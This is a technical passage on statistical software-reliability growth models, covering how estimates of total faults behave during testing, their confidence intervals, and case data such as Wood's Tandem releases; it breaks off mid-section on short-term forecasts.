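Simulations leave out imperfect repairs, changing code and uneven effort, all present in Wood's study at Tandem. Wood followed a subset of products through the testing of four major releases and counted only defects in the two most severe of four grades, because testers seldom reported milder ones. Each week Wood refitted the Goel–Okumoto curve to the running count by least squares, and a year after release compared the estimates with the total faults found in testing and in the field. To protect confidential data, Wood rescaled all counts and hours so that Release 1 had 100 faults and 10,000 hours of testing.

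The table gives the estimated totals, with effort measured in test hours except in the last column.

| Week | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Release 4, calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | – | 163 | – | – |
| 9 | – | – | 107 | – | – |
| 10 | 98 | 203 | 93 | 84 | no fit |
| 11 | 107 | 192 | 87 | 53 | no fit |
| 12 | 116 | 179 | 84 | 44 | no fit |
| 13 | 123 | 178 | – | 45 | no fit |
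| 14 | 129 | 184 | – | 46 | no fit |
| 15 | 129 | 184 | – | 48 | 457 |
| 16 | 134 | 183 | – | 48 | 178 |
| 17 | 139 | 182 | – | 50 | 125 |
| 18 | 138 | 183 | – | 51 | 101 |
| 19 | 135 | 184 | – | 52 | 85 |
| 20 | 133 | – | – | – | – |
| Known after a year | 134 | 128 | 81 | 51 | 51 |

The estimated total for Release 3 fell from either 5,000 or 400 in week 7, depending on the units of test time, to 163 in week 8 and 84 at the end of testing in week 12. The final estimate was close to the 81 faults that Tandem knew of after a year. The estimated number of faults remaining fell from 109 to 23 between weeks 8 and 12, mainly because testers found only seven more faults in that time.

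Maximum likelihood gave a similar pattern for Release 3, with estimated totals of 124 in week 8 and 78 in week 12. If we treat the rescaled counts as actual counts, the variance formula gives a standard error of about 63% for the week 8 estimate and 18% for the week 12 estimate. The fall from 124 to 78 is well within the week 8 standard error.

For Release 4, Wood tried calendar time as well as test hours. With calendar time, the fitting software found no solution until week 15. The estimated total then dropped from 457 faults to 85 in four weeks, during which the testers found three faults. The estimates based on test hours stayed between 48 and 52 over the same weeks. Calendar time keeps running when a serious defect or a scheduling conflict stops the tests, so it can hide a decline in discoveries per hour of testing.

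The weekly counts may explain why the calendar fits failed. If each discovery is placed in the middle of its week, the mean discovery time in weeks 10, 11 and 13 was past the halfway point of the elapsed time, so a maximum likelihood total would have been infinite. In weeks 12 and 14 the mean was only just before halfway, so the total would have been very large. The condition is not exactly the same for Wood's least-squares fits, but they also require a visible bend in the curve.

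Even small differences in timing affected the early fits. Wood had only weekly counts and wanted to test whether exact discovery times would help. Wood assigned the Release 4 discoveries to random times within their weeks, and then tried spacing them evenly. Neither change moved any fault by more than a week. In week 10, the estimated total was 84 with the weekly counts, 149 with the random times and 116 with the even spacing. By week 13, the three estimates were 45, 46 and 46.

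### Deciding when an estimate has settled

Wood argued that managers would ignore a model that predicted 50 remaining defects one week and 200 the next, so Wood proposed a rule of thumb that the estimated total should change by no more than 10% from week to week. At Tandem, and in earlier studies Wood cites, estimates usually became stable after about 60% of the test period. Measured in test hours, the Tandem figure was about 70%.

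A team cannot know when it has reached the 60% point of testing until testing ends. In week 6 of a planned ten-week test, it may think it has reached that point. If it then extends testing to fifteen weeks because of the estimate, week 6 was only the 40% point. Delays and early releases also move the 60% point.

The share of the test period completed also stands in for the share of faults found. About 60% of the way through the four Tandem tests, testers had found between 59% and 78% of the faults known a year after release. In that range, the variance formula begins to give manageable errors for programs with a hundred or more faults. A team whose whole test uncovers only 30% of the faults has no reason to expect a stable estimate 60% of the way through its schedule.

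The 10% rule is easier to apply during a test, but the Tandem data show two weaknesses. In Release 1, no weekly change in the table exceeds 10%, yet the estimated total rose 42%, from 98 in week 10 to 139 in week 17. By week 17 the testers had found 99 faults, one more than the total estimated in week 10. A manager who had accepted the week 10 estimate because the weekly changes were small would have expected 23 more faults, but 59 more turned up by the end of the first year in use. Comparing estimates several weeks apart would have revealed the drift.

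An estimate can also meet the rule too late to be useful. The estimated total for Release 3 changed by 34% in week 9 and 13% in week 10. It first met the rule in week 11, when 98% of the test hours were complete.

Release 2 appears to show a stable estimate that was wrong. The estimated total stayed between 182 and 184 from week 14 onwards, but only 128 faults were known after a year. The fit had predicted 64 remaining faults, and only eight were found in the field. However, Release 2 was a preliminary version with very few customers, so many faults may have gone unnoticed. Wood's model for Releases 2 and 3 combined came much closer to the number found. The Release 2 figures do not establish how large the error was, but they show that an estimate can remain steady and still differ greatly from the number of faults found.

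Gentzler and Andrews (1990), in *Data stability in an application of a software reliability model*, fitted the Goel–Okumoto model to a large development project and found its early estimates inaccurate because reliability had not yet grown enough. They then devised a simple check to decide when testing had progressed far enough for a reasonable estimate. The check uses the data instead of the schedule, so it doesn't require guessing when testing will end. It still cannot produce an estimate any earlier, because the curve has to bend first.

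### Borrowing the missing information

Taking one of the parameters from previous projects can also steady an early estimate. Malaiya, von Mayrhauser and Srimani (1993), in *An Examination of Fault Exposure Ratio*, warn that early failure rates are noisy and that growth models fitted to them can be grossly wrong. They recommend using parameter values known before testing begins. They note that the number of defects per thousand lines of code at the start of system testing varies little within one organisation, so past projects can supply an estimate of the total.

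The detection rate is harder to take from other projects. Malaiya and colleagues cite a study of 13 systems by Musa and others, who adjusted each system's detection rate for program size and processor speed. The highest adjusted rate was still about 7.5 times the lowest. Early in testing, the estimated total is roughly n/(bT), so using half the true rate would roughly double the estimate. Fixing the rate in advance would stop the estimate from swinging from week to week, but it could stay too high or too low.

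*Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (Kim, Ryu and Baik, 2025) proposes using artificial data when an organisation has no suitable past projects. The method generates discovery curves from four growth formulas, including Goel–Okumoto, selects those that resemble the current project, and trains a neural network on them to forecast future discoveries. On 60 real datasets, it was up to 23.3% more accurate than the traditional models, although too much artificial data made the forecasts worse.

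This is evidence that borrowed patterns can improve forecasts of the discovery curve, which is easier than estimating the total from the curve's early part. Kim and colleagues generate each artificial curve until it reaches 95% of its total or 512 time steps, and all four formulas eventually level off. When the real record is still almost straight, any bend in the forecast must come mainly from the artificial curves. A total read from such a forecast would depend on whether the new program's curve resembles the artificial ones, which can't be determined from the early discoveries.

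## Confidence intervals from small counts

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, applied to many test records, should produce intervals containing the true total 95% of the time. This rate describes the method, not the chance that the total lies inside any one interval. A method can achieve it even if some of its intervals are very wide or have no upper limit. With few discoveries, the usual methods either fail to achieve the 95% rate or give an infinite upper limit.

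### Three ways to build an interval

The simplest interval is symmetric and extends two standard errors either side of the estimate. For the five faults found on days 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 of a ten-day test, it runs from about −20 to 39. The lower limit can be impossible even with larger counts. Forty discoveries at a fitted exposure of 1 give an estimate of 63 and a symmetric interval from 17 to 109, although the testers have already found 40 faults. The method wrongly treats errors above and below the estimate as equally large.

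A second method, which Wood used with maximum likelihood, starts with an interval for the detection rate b and converts each end into a total with the formula a = n/(1 − e^(−bT)). When the exact discovery times are known, the standard error of the fitted exposure x is

1 / √(n[1/x² − e^x/(e^x − 1)²]).

In the five-discovery example, the fitted exposure is 0.73 with a standard error of 1.57, so the 95% limits are −2.35 and 3.80. The upper limit corresponds to a total of 5.1 faults. The lower limit is negative, which would mean that discoveries speed up, and the formula then gives a total of −0.5. The estimated total becomes infinite as the exposure falls to zero, so the interval for the total has no finite upper end whenever the lower limit for the exposure is zero or less. This is always the case with three discoveries or fewer, because the lower limit is 1.96 standard errors below the fitted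 exposure, which is itself at most √n standard errors above zero, and √3 is less than 1.96.

The transformed interval is suitably asymmetric, and its lower end is always above the number of faults found. But it is calculated as if that number exactly equalled the curve's prediction. This leaves out chance variation in the count, so the lower end is too high for an expected total.

The likelihood interval avoids that problem. The method fits b separately for each possible total a, then compares the probability of the record under that total with its probability under the best-fitting total. The 95% interval contains every total under which the record is at least 15% as probable as under the best one. The 15% cutoff is e^(−3.84/2), because in large samples twice the logarithm of the probability ratio follows a chi-squared distribution, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

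| Method | 5 discoveries, estimate 9.7 | 40 discoveries, estimate 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −20 to 39 | 17 to 109 |
| Transformed from b | 5.1 to infinity | 46 to infinity |
| Likelihood | 2.3 to infinity | 38 to infinity |

The likelihood interval for the expected total, based on five discoveries, starts at 2.3. Unlike the symmetric interval's lower limit, this one is valid, because the expected total is a mean and can be smaller than the number of faults found. If the expected total is 2.3, about 8% of programs contain five or more faults. The actual total cannot be below five, and a likelihood interval for it, from the Jelinski–Moranda model, runs from 5 to infinity on the same data.

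### When the upper end is infinite

The likelihood interval for the expected total has no upper end whenever the record is compatible with a constant discovery rate. To see why, fix b and use the best a for it, n/(1 − e^(−x)). Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood becomes

n[ln(x/(1 − e^(−x))) − x·(mean discovery time)/T].

As x shrinks to zero and the total becomes infinite, this expression goes to zero. Its value at the fitted x is therefore the advantage of the best finite total over an infinite one. Beyond the best estimate, the likelihood falls steadily towards its constant-rate value as the total grows. If that value is still above the cut-off, no finite total is large enough to exclude. The upper end is infinite when

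2n[ln(x/(1 − e^(−x))) − x·(mean discovery time)/T] < 3.84

at the fitted x. The left side is also the usual likelihood-ratio statistic for testing whether the rate is constant, so an infinite upper end and a failure to reject a constant rate at the 5% level are the same event.

For the five-discovery record, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 0.22, which means the record is 90% as probable under an infinite total as under the best estimate of 9.7. For the forty discoveries, the statistic is 3.25, still below the 95% cutoff of 3.84.

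The table shows how early the discoveries must come, on average, for the confidence interval's upper end to be finite. The last column gives the fitted total at that threshold, so any higher estimate from the same number of discoveries has an infinite upper end.

| Discoveries | Mean discovery time must be before | Fitted fraction found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20T | over 99% | 3.02 |
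| 5 | 0.26T | 97% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 0.29T | 94% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.32T | 90% | 11.1 |
| 20 | 0.37T | 79% | 25 |
| 50 | 0.42T | 62% | 80 |
| 100 | 0.44T | 49% | 202 |

With five discoveries, the confidence interval for the total has a finite upper end only if the estimate leaves less than one fault to find. For large counts, the exposure needed for a finite upper end is roughly 6.8/√n, so with 1,000 discoveries the fitted fraction of faults already found must be at least about 19%.

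These conditions apply to the fitted fraction, which can differ greatly from the true fraction. When testers have found five faults at a true exposure of 1, only about one record in ten gives a confidence interval with a finite upper limit. At an exposure of 3, where testers can expect to have found 95% of the faults, fewer than half do.

The cut-off of 3.84 is a large-sample value, and five is not a large sample. This case can be checked exactly. At a constant rate, the five discovery times are scattered uniformly over the test, so their sum divided by T behaves like the sum of five random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that this sum is at most s, for s between 1 and 2, is

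[s⁵ − 5(s − 1)⁵] / 120.

The table's cut-off, 0.257T before rounding, corresponds to s = 1.285, which gives a chance of 2.9%. The chance should be 2.5%, because the other half of the 5% covers records in which discoveries speed up. Lowering the cut-off to 0.249T brings the chance to 2.5% and raises the fitted fraction from 96.8% to 97.3%. The approximation therefore gives a finite upper end slightly too often.

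The same cut-off does much worse with the Jelinski–Moranda likelihood, which gives more weight to small totals. With five discoveries, the interval has a finite upper end if the mean discovery time is before 0.355T. When the discovery rate is constant, this happens in 13% of records, about five times as often as intended. An interval for the actual total therefore needs an exact method when the count is this small.

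### Exact limits for the actual total

Finkelstein and colleagues built such a method in two steps. The first step sets limits for the detection rate using the sum of the discovery times. For a given number of discoveries, the distribution of this sum depends on the rate but not on the total number of faults, so the limits need no large-sample approximation. In the second step, each rate limit determines the probability that testers would have found any particular fault by now, and the binomial distribution then gives the totals that could plausibly have produced the number found. A 95% interval allows a 1.25% chance of error for each of four limits, two for the rate and two for the total. The intervals are wider than they need to be, but their coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate and total.

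The upper end is infinite when a constant rate would have more than the allowed 1.25% chance of producing a sum as small as the observed one. In the five-discovery example, that chance is 33%.

Finkelstein and colleagues applied the method to sixteen of Musa's failure records. Four had an infinite upper end. The table shows a selection.

| Record | Faults found | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
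| System 3 | 38 | 38 | 38 to 45 |
| System 14C | 36 | 47 | 36 to infinity |
| System SS4 | 196 | 435 | 264 to 26,515 |
| System SS1B | 375 | 2,535 | 814 to infinity |
| System SS2 | 192 | infinite | 450 to infinity |

Systems 3 and 14C have almost the same number of discoveries, but discoveries slowed sharply only in System 3. The 375 discoveries in SS1B were still too few, because the best estimate implies that testers had found 15% of the faults, and a record of that size needs a fitted fraction of about 30%.

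For the same records, Osborne and Severini had calculated intervals that all have finite upper limits, including 860 to 11,189 for SS1B. They took a weighted average of the likelihood over possible parameter values instead of maximising it. When the record shows hardly any decline, the upper limit depends partly on the weight given to very low detection rates. Their method also relies on the total being large, while the guarantee of Finkelstein and colleagues does not.

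Exact upper limits also show how much an interval can change as testing continues. Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, derived these limits for a test that stops at the nth failure and applied them to the aircraft-movement system. A dash means the limit was infinite or very large.

| Failures so far | Best estimate | 70% upper limit | 95% upper limit |
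|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 123 | – | – |
| 14 | 16 | 18 | 60 |
| 20 | 111 | – | – |
| 30 | 39 | 46 | 113 |
| 34 | 38 | 41 | 54 |
| 38 | 47 | 51 | 80 |
| 40 | 47 | 50 | 69 |

After 14 failures, the 70% upper confidence limit was 18 faults, but the system went on to produce at least 40. The count did not exceed the 95% limit of 60. After 20 failures there was no useful limit, and Spreij notes that many of the stages left out of the published results also had infinite limits. Spreij also warns that when a record only just excludes a constant rate, a slight change in the confidence level changes the upper limit disproportionately. A finite limit of several thousand therefore deserves little more trust than an infinite one.

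### Tandem's intervals

Wood calculated intervals for Tandem's Release 4 every week. Their limits are at 5% and 95%, so they are 90% intervals and are narrower than 95% intervals from the same data. Tandem knew of 51 faults a year after release.

| Week | Faults found | Maximum likelihood | Classical least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 32 | 43 (36 to 68) | 49 (20 to 78) |
| 12 | 32 | 38 (35 to 46) | 36 (31 to 42) |
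| 15 | 39 | 54 (46 to 82) | 61 (21 to 100) |
| 17 | 41 | 57 (48 to 88) | 66 (22 to 110) |
| 18 | 42 | 63 (51 to 111) | 325 (−3,196 to 3,846) |

In week 12 the testers found no new faults, and the maximum likelihood interval shrank to 35–46, which excludes the eventual known total of 51. By week 18 the interval was nearly twice as wide as in week 11, even though the testers had found ten more faults. Wood wanted a useful model's intervals to shrink during testing, and these did not.

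A symmetric interval can fail badly, as the least-squares interval for week 18 shows. Classical least squares fits the logarithm of each week's discovery rate. In week 18, testers found one fault in only six rescaled hours of testing, so that week's rate was dozens of times higher than usual. The fit gave that week the same weight as weeks with a thousand hours of testing. The estimate jumped from 66 to 325, and the standard error was so large that the interval's lower end fell below minus three thousand.

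Wood's preferred fit, to the running count, had the opposite problem. Its intervals for weeks 12 to 14 were 39 to 50, 40 to 50 and 42 to 51, all too narrow to include its final estimate of 52. The calculation assumes that each week's error is independent of the last, but errors in a running count carry over from week to week, so the record contains less information than assumed. Wood found none of the intervals satisfactory but considered those from maximum likelihood the most credible.

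Even the published intervals may be too narrow for the counts printed beside them. With 42 discoveries and an estimate of 63 total faults, the transformed method gives a 90% interval of about 49 to 240 when the exact discovery times are known, and weekly totals contain slightly less information than exact times. Wood notes that maximum likelihood intervals do not scale with the rescaled counts, so the published intervals may come from larger real counts. For a program that really had 42 discoveries, the upper limit of a 95% interval would be over 1,000.

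### Replacing an infinite end with a number

For the Jelinski–Moranda setting, Joe and Reid proposed a point estimate that stays finite even when the likelihood interval has no upper limit. It is the harmonic mean of the interval's two ends, 2/(1/L + 1/U), where L is the lower end and U the upper. If U is infinite, 1/U is zero and the estimate is 2L. Averaging reciprocals makes some sense here because an infinite total becomes zero on that scale. Simulations in *Statistical Analysis of Software Reliability Models* (van Pul, 1993) also show that the reciprocal of the estimated total is much less skewed than the estimate itself.

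With five discoveries, the 95% likelihood interval for the actual total runs from 5 to infinity for any mean discovery time between about 0.36T and 0.76T. Joe and Reid's estimate, the harmonic mean of the two ends, is then exactly ten, whether discoveries were slowing down or speeding up. The estimate is stable because it largely ignores when the discoveries happened. It is a reasonable compromise if someone must have a single number, but here it does little more than double the number found.

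The parametric bootstrap is a more ambitious remedy. The tester fits the model, simulates many new records from the fitted curve, refits the model to each one and builds an interval from the spread of the new estimates. van Pul proved that these intervals have the right coverage in the limit as the number of faults grows. A limit in the length of the test would not work, as Geurts and colleagues had also argued, because endless testing finds every fault and leaves nothing to estimate. The large-sample theory therefore applies to programs with many faults, when testers have found an appreciable share of them but not nearly all.

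Fifty faults are too few for that limit to be a good guide. Van Pul compared four kinds of 95% interval for simulated programs with 50 faults at an exposure of 1, by which point testers find about 32 of them. The studentised bootstrap in the table divides each simulated error by its own standard error.

| Method | Contains the true total | Upper end too low | Lower end too high |
|---|---|---|---|
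| Symmetric | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Likelihood | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Plain bootstrap | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 81% | 7% | 12% |

For programs with 500 faults, the symmetric interval contained the true total 91% of the time and the likelihood interval 95%. With 5,000 faults, both reached 95%.

van Pul's main 50-fault simulation left out 973 of 10,000 records as having no finite estimate. That is well above the expected 3%, so some of them probably had very large finite estimates. When van Pul put these records back, with infinity as their upper end, the likelihood interval's coverage was 94%.

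The likelihood interval achieves its coverage partly because its upper end is infinite when the data do not bound the total. At 50 faults and an exposure of 1, the condition derived above makes the upper end infinite in more than 60% of records. Van Pul found that both bootstraps always gave a finite upper end. Van Pul considered infinite limits less informative in one sense, but added that it could be important to know when the data cannot exclude a constant rate.

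The five-discovery record shows the risk in choosing a finite interval with 81% coverage over an infinite one with 94%, even if a tester finds the finite one more useful. If the fitted curve, with its total of 9.7, were exactly right, about 32% of new records simulated from it would have an infinite estimate. A 95% interval taken from the percentiles of the simulated estimates leaves only 2.5% of them above its upper end, so that end is infinite too. Discarding the infinite estimates lowers the upper end to about 70, but it removes the results that showed the problem.

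Other forms of the bootstrap give a finite upper limit because of how they calculate it. The plain version usually subtracts the simulated errors from the original estimate. A simulated total cannot be below zero, so the upper limit cannot exceed twice the estimate, or about 19 in this example, however weak the evidence of a decline.

No refinement can make the upper end always finite and still give 95% coverage for every possible total. Suppose a method gives a finite upper end for every record of five discoveries, and 99% of those ends are below 1,000 when the discovery rate is constant. If a program has a million faults, all so hard to find that testers have found only five, its discovery rate has hardly changed. Its records therefore look just like constant-rate ones, and the interval misses the true total about 99% of the time. Raising the limit from 1,000 only moves the failure to programs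 with more faults. A simulation with 50 faults at an exposure of 1 never includes such a program, so it cannot reveal this failure.

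## Whether a clear decline settles the total

When a discovery curve is still nearly straight, the usual advice is to keep testing until the discovery rate has clearly fallen. Wood says the curve must begin to bend before the total can be estimated, because the estimate depends on how quickly the rate is falling.

If the Goel–Okumoto model is correct, waiting for a clear decline in the discovery rate works. A falling rate makes the estimate finite, and the error shrinks as the rate keeps falling. For an expected total of 100 faults, the standard error is 87% when testers have found 39% of the faults, 29% when they have found 63%, and 13% when they have found 86%. At 86%, the discovery rate is about a seventh of its starting value, which most testers would call a clear decline.

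### What endless testing leaves unknown

Beyond that point, more testing barely improves the estimate of the expected total. With 95% of the faults found, the standard error is still 11%, and it never falls below 10%. Jeske and Pham's *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* proves that the model's estimates are not consistent as the test gets longer, meaning that their error does not shrink towards zero as the data accumulate. This matters in practice because extending the test is the most natural way to improve a program before release.

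The fitting equation shows why the estimates stop improving. Suppose testers eventually find all the faults, n of them. As T keeps growing, the term T/(e^(bT) − 1) vanishes and the equation becomes

1/b = mean discovery time.

As testing continues without new discoveries, the estimate of b settles at the reciprocal of the mean discovery time, the fitted fraction found goes to 1, and the estimated total settles at n, the number of faults found. But n is one draw from a distribution with mean a, so as an estimate of a it still has a relative error of about 1/√a, or 45% if the expected total is 5.

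Changing the estimation method does not help. Nayak, Bose and Kundu (2008), in *On inconsistency of estimators of parameters of non-homogeneous Poisson process models*, prove that no consistent estimates exist for any model of this family with a finite expected total. For example, a program has exactly six faults 15% of the time if the expected total is 5, and 12% of the time if it is 8. A tester who has found all six has all the data there will ever be, and they barely favour 5 over 8.

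The estimated total is consistent in van Pul's setting, where the number of faults grows instead of the length of the test. As the number of faults grows, the ratio of the estimated total to the true one approaches 1, the errors become normally distributed, and no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller spread. For the Jelinski–Moranda model at an exposure of 1, the standard error is 27% with 100 faults, 8.6% with 1,000 and 2.7% with 10,000. This helps with large programs, but a small program has a fixed number of faults, so its estimate can't be improved this way.

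Someone judging one system needs the actual total, because its users will meet only the faults in that system. Endless testing would reveal that number. Even if testing stops well short of that, uncertainty about the expected total, a, does little harm. If a is 5 and the exposure is 3, the expected number of faults remaining is 0.25, and a 45% error in a changes this by only 0.11. The expected total matters more to someone who wants to apply it to another program, such as the same team's next release. One program provides only one observation for estimating it, however long the test lasted.

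### Easy faults go first

So far, we have assumed that every fault has the same detection rate. If the rates differ, testers tend to find the easily detected faults first, and the discovery rate can fall steeply while most of the faults remain undiscovered.

Suppose a program has 5 easy faults, each with a detection rate of 0.1 per hour, and 100 hard ones, each a thousand times harder to find. An easy fault takes 10 hours to appear on average, and a hard one takes 10,000. The overall discovery rate after t hours is about

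0.5e^(−0.1t) + 0.01e^(−0.0001t).

In a program with 100 faults, five of them easy to find, the discovery rate starts at 0.51 faults per hour and falls 97%, to 0.013, by hour 50. If all faults were equally easy to find, that drop would mean testers had found 97% of them. In fact, they have probably found the five easy ones, or 5% of the total.

A typical record would show discoveries at hours 2, 4.5, 8, 12.5 and 23, and nothing more by hour 50. There is a 61% chance that no hard fault has appeared by then. The mean discovery time is 10 hours, a fifth of the way through the test, and the decline is 2.3 standard deviations on the trend test. The Goel–Okumoto estimate is 5.04 and the Jelinski–Moranda estimate is exactly 5. The program contains 105 faults, but the 95% likelihood interval for the expected total ends at about 11. If one hard fault appears at hour 40, the Goel–Okumoto estimate rises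 only to 6.4.

Testers could expect nine or ten more discoveries over the next 1,000 hours. These would show that the first estimate was wrong but would not give a better one, because the testers would be at the start of a second, nearly straight discovery curve.

Whether the hard faults matter depends on how much use the program will get. One customer running it for 50 hours would probably meet none of them. A thousand customers running it for 100 hours each would together meet each hard fault about ten times, if nobody repaired it.

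Wang, Yip and Hayakawa (2002), in *A frailty model for detecting number of faults in a system*, measured the error in simulations. They drew each fault's detection rate from a gamma distribution whose standard deviation equalled its mean, and recorded repeat finds as well as discoveries. They estimated the total with and without allowing for the unequal rates. With 100 faults, of which testers could expect to find 70, the equal-rates model gave an average total of 73. Its average estimated standard error was about 2, although the estimates varied by about 5.

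The result was more misleading when testers had found 90 of the 100 faults. The equal-rates model then gave an average total of 90, missing all ten remaining faults, with an estimated standard error of 0.07. By that stage the average fault would have come up about nine times. If all faults were equally easy to find, the chance of one escaping for so long would be about 1 in 8,000, but the ten that had escaped were harder to find. The estimate was no better for larger programs. With 1,000 faults, it averaged 900, with an estimated standard error of 0.21.

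Allowing for unequal rates removes much of this bias but requires more data. Wang and colleagues also simulated ordinary testing, in which no fault is found twice, and fitted a model with an extra parameter for how much the rates vary. With 100 faults and an expected 80% found, the procedure failed in 42.5% of records. It failed in 8.2% of records with 1,000 faults and in none with 5,000.

The same procedure, applied to 43 failures of the aircraft-movement system, found no variation in detection rates and gave a total of 45.5. That may be correct, but the procedure could easily miss any variation in such a small record. In the simulations with 100 faults and 80% found, the true value of the variation parameter was 1, but its estimates averaged 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.52.

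### Different curves through the same decline

Tandem's Release 1 showed a very clear decline in fault discovery. Testers found 16 faults in 519 rescaled hours in the first week, and one fault in 1,077 rescaled hours in the last three weeks. Wood fitted several growth formulas to this record. In the table, the delayed S-shaped curve assumes that testing is less efficient at first, so the discovery rate rises before it falls. The Yamada exponential model is meant to account for changes in testing effort. The Pareto model assumes that faults have different detection rates and that testers remove the easiest first.

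| Model | Week 10 | Week 12 | Week 14 | Week 17 | Week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 71 | 82 | 91 | 99 | 102 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 98 | 116 | 129 | 139 | 133 |
| Yamada exponential | 152 | 181 | 204 | 220 | 213 |
| Pareto | 757 | 833 | 735 | 631 | 462 |
| Faults found so far | 75 | 86 | 93 | 99 | 100 |

At week 20, the models' estimates of the number of remaining faults were 2, 33, 113 and 362. A year later Tandem knew of 134 faults in all, so 34 had remained at week 20 and the Goel–Okumoto estimate of 33 was almost exactly right.

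It is much harder to see how a tester could have chosen that model in week 20. A tester looking for a stable estimate would have ruled out the Pareto model, whose estimate fell by 27% in the last three weeks. But the S-shaped and Yamada estimates each changed by only about 3% over the same weeks, less than the Goel–Okumoto estimate did, even though one was 24% too low and the other 59% too high. Checking for stability had also failed to show that the estimate for Release 2 was too high. The tester could have discounted the S-shaped curve because the discovery rate had been highest at the start, but that argument does not separate the other three models, which all describe a rate that falls throughout.

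The figure of 134 also does not prove that the Pareto total was wrong, because it counts only faults found within a year. A fault that appears once in a century of use would not be among them. For planning support after release, though, Tandem needed the figure of 134, and the Pareto estimate would have predicted it poorly.

In *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991), Miller and Ariela Sofer avoided choosing a formula by assuming only what every reasonable curve has in common, which is that the discovery rate falls smoothly. The rate never rises, its fall keeps slowing, and its higher derivatives continue to alternate in sign. Miller had already shown that steady random testing with perfect repairs produces such a rate whatever the mix of easy and hard faults. Conversely, virtually every rate of this kind can arise from some reliability growth process.

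Sofer and Miller divide the test into equal blocks of time, find the smoothly falling sequence closest to the observed counts, and work out the highest and lowest ways to continue it. Suppose the fitted numbers of discoveries in the last three blocks are 9, 6 and 4. The rate cannot rise, so the highest continuation has 4 discoveries in every future block. Because the fall must keep slowing, the next drop can be no larger than the last drop of 2. The lowest continuation therefore has 2 discoveries in the next block and none after that. Over the next ten blocks, the number of new discoveries could be anything from 2 to 40.

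The upper bound is a straight line, so it never levels off at a total. Adding a constraint on the next derivative can make the bound curve at first, but in general it still ends as a rising straight line. A smoothly falling rate therefore limits the number of discoveries over any stated period, but not the total number of faults. A finite upper limit on the total requires a further assumption, such as equal detection rates.

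The bounds also leave out chance error, because they are calculated as if the fitted sequence were exact. Sofer and Miller used the bounds to forecast the next quarter of the test in simulations with an average of 40 discoveries. The upper and lower bounds coincided in about half of the records, and they contained the true expected number only 6% to 40% of the time, depending on the process. The bounds give the range that a smooth decline permits and cannot serve as confidence intervals.

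The same simulations show that a wrong formula can produce large forecast errors even over a short period. In one case, the true discovery rate followed a declining power law, which implies no finite total, and 3.8 further discoveries were expected on average. The Goel–Okumoto curve predicted 1.4. In another case, the data came from a Goel–Okumoto curve with 0.5 further discoveries expected, and the power-law formula predicted 4.8.

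### Fewer discoveries or less searching

A decline in weekly discoveries is also weak evidence about the total if testers were running fewer tests. In the last three weeks of Tandem's Release 4, testers found one fault a week, down from an earlier average of 2.4. But they ran only 297 rescaled hours of tests in those three weeks, whereas they had often run more than 700 in a single week before. Discoveries per thousand hours rose from 3.5 to 10. Three faults are too few to show that the underlying rate had risen, but nothing in the record suggests that it had fallen. The steep drop in the calendar-time estimate near the end of that test therefore came partly from the reduction in testing.

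Counting hours of testing does not help if the tests can no longer find new faults. Wood observed that "the code also learns the old tests", meaning that developers have already repaired the faults those tests can reveal. Tandem kept adding new tests to its library. If a team does not, its discovery rate will fall towards zero however many faults remain in the program.

A correct description of a fitted curve can be wrong about the underlying process. Huynh measured how often this happens with turning points, where the discovery rate switches between rising and falling, using 1,000 simulated failure histories. The histories came from ten kinds of process, with either 100 or 500 failures expected in each history. Huynh's method classified the fitted curves correctly, but in 355 of the histories the fitted curve had a different number of turning points from the process that generated the data.

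Huynh then tested a procedure that puts an uncertainty band around the fitted curve's bend and lists every number of turning points compatible with the band. In 500 of the histories, the list always included every number the formula allowed, which was safe but uninformative. In another 200, the true turning point was close to the end of the record, so the procedure had to determine whether the rate had begun to fall at all. It gave a single answer in 22 of them, and 11 of those answers were wrong. The bands were also too narrow for one kind of process, containing the true curve in only 29 of 50 histories when they were meant to contain it 90% of the time.

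Huynh chose many of these processes because they were close to a boundary between shapes, so the error rates would probably be lower for ordinary test records. Another procedure might also do better than the one tested. But the simulated histories were large by the standards of software testing, and the same difficulty appears in the study's real records. For a system called TROPICO, with 461 recorded failures, the Goel–Okumoto curve has no turning point, the curves from two other formulas have one, and the curve from a fourth has two. A Goel–Okumoto curve can never have a turning point, because the formula's discovery rate always falls, whatever the data. A declining Goel–Okumoto curve is therefore not evidence of a decline. That evidence has to come from the discovery times themselves, as in the trend test.

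Security researchers have argued for years about whether a long search uses up the faults. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) call the question open in *SoK*, a review of how AI models find and repair security vulnerabilities. They cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software, and another that found a decline in discoveries in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. The OpenBSD result shows that discoveries can fall after a sustained search, but it does not by itself show how much of the fall came from there being fewer faults left and how much from auditors running out of new ways to look.

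Discoveries can increase sharply when the method of search changes. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, as AI agents became able to find them without human help. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code became several times more common. Those bugs had been there throughout the years when few were reported, so the low number of reports did not mean that few bugs remained.

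The surge does not show how many vulnerabilities are left either. Some researchers and companies expect the supply to run out once AI has searched the existing code. If they are right, discoveries should surge and then fall. But the same pattern would appear if the agents had exhausted only the bugs they find easily. Repeat finds of the same bug can help distinguish a small supply from a weak search, but a list of first discoveries leaves out the repeats.

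## What the same discoveries can support

Testers can measure how often new faults have been turning up, and estimate roughly how many to expect in the next few days, even when they cannot tell how many faults a program contains. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates the question "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?" A few early discoveries provide some evidence about the second question but little about the first.

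### The current rate and short forecasts

Take again the five faults found on days 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 of a ten-day test. The Goel–Okumoto fit gives a current discovery rate of

nb / (e^(bT) − 1),

which is 0.34 faults per day. Over the next h days, the expected number of discoveries is

(a − n)(1 − e^(−bh)).

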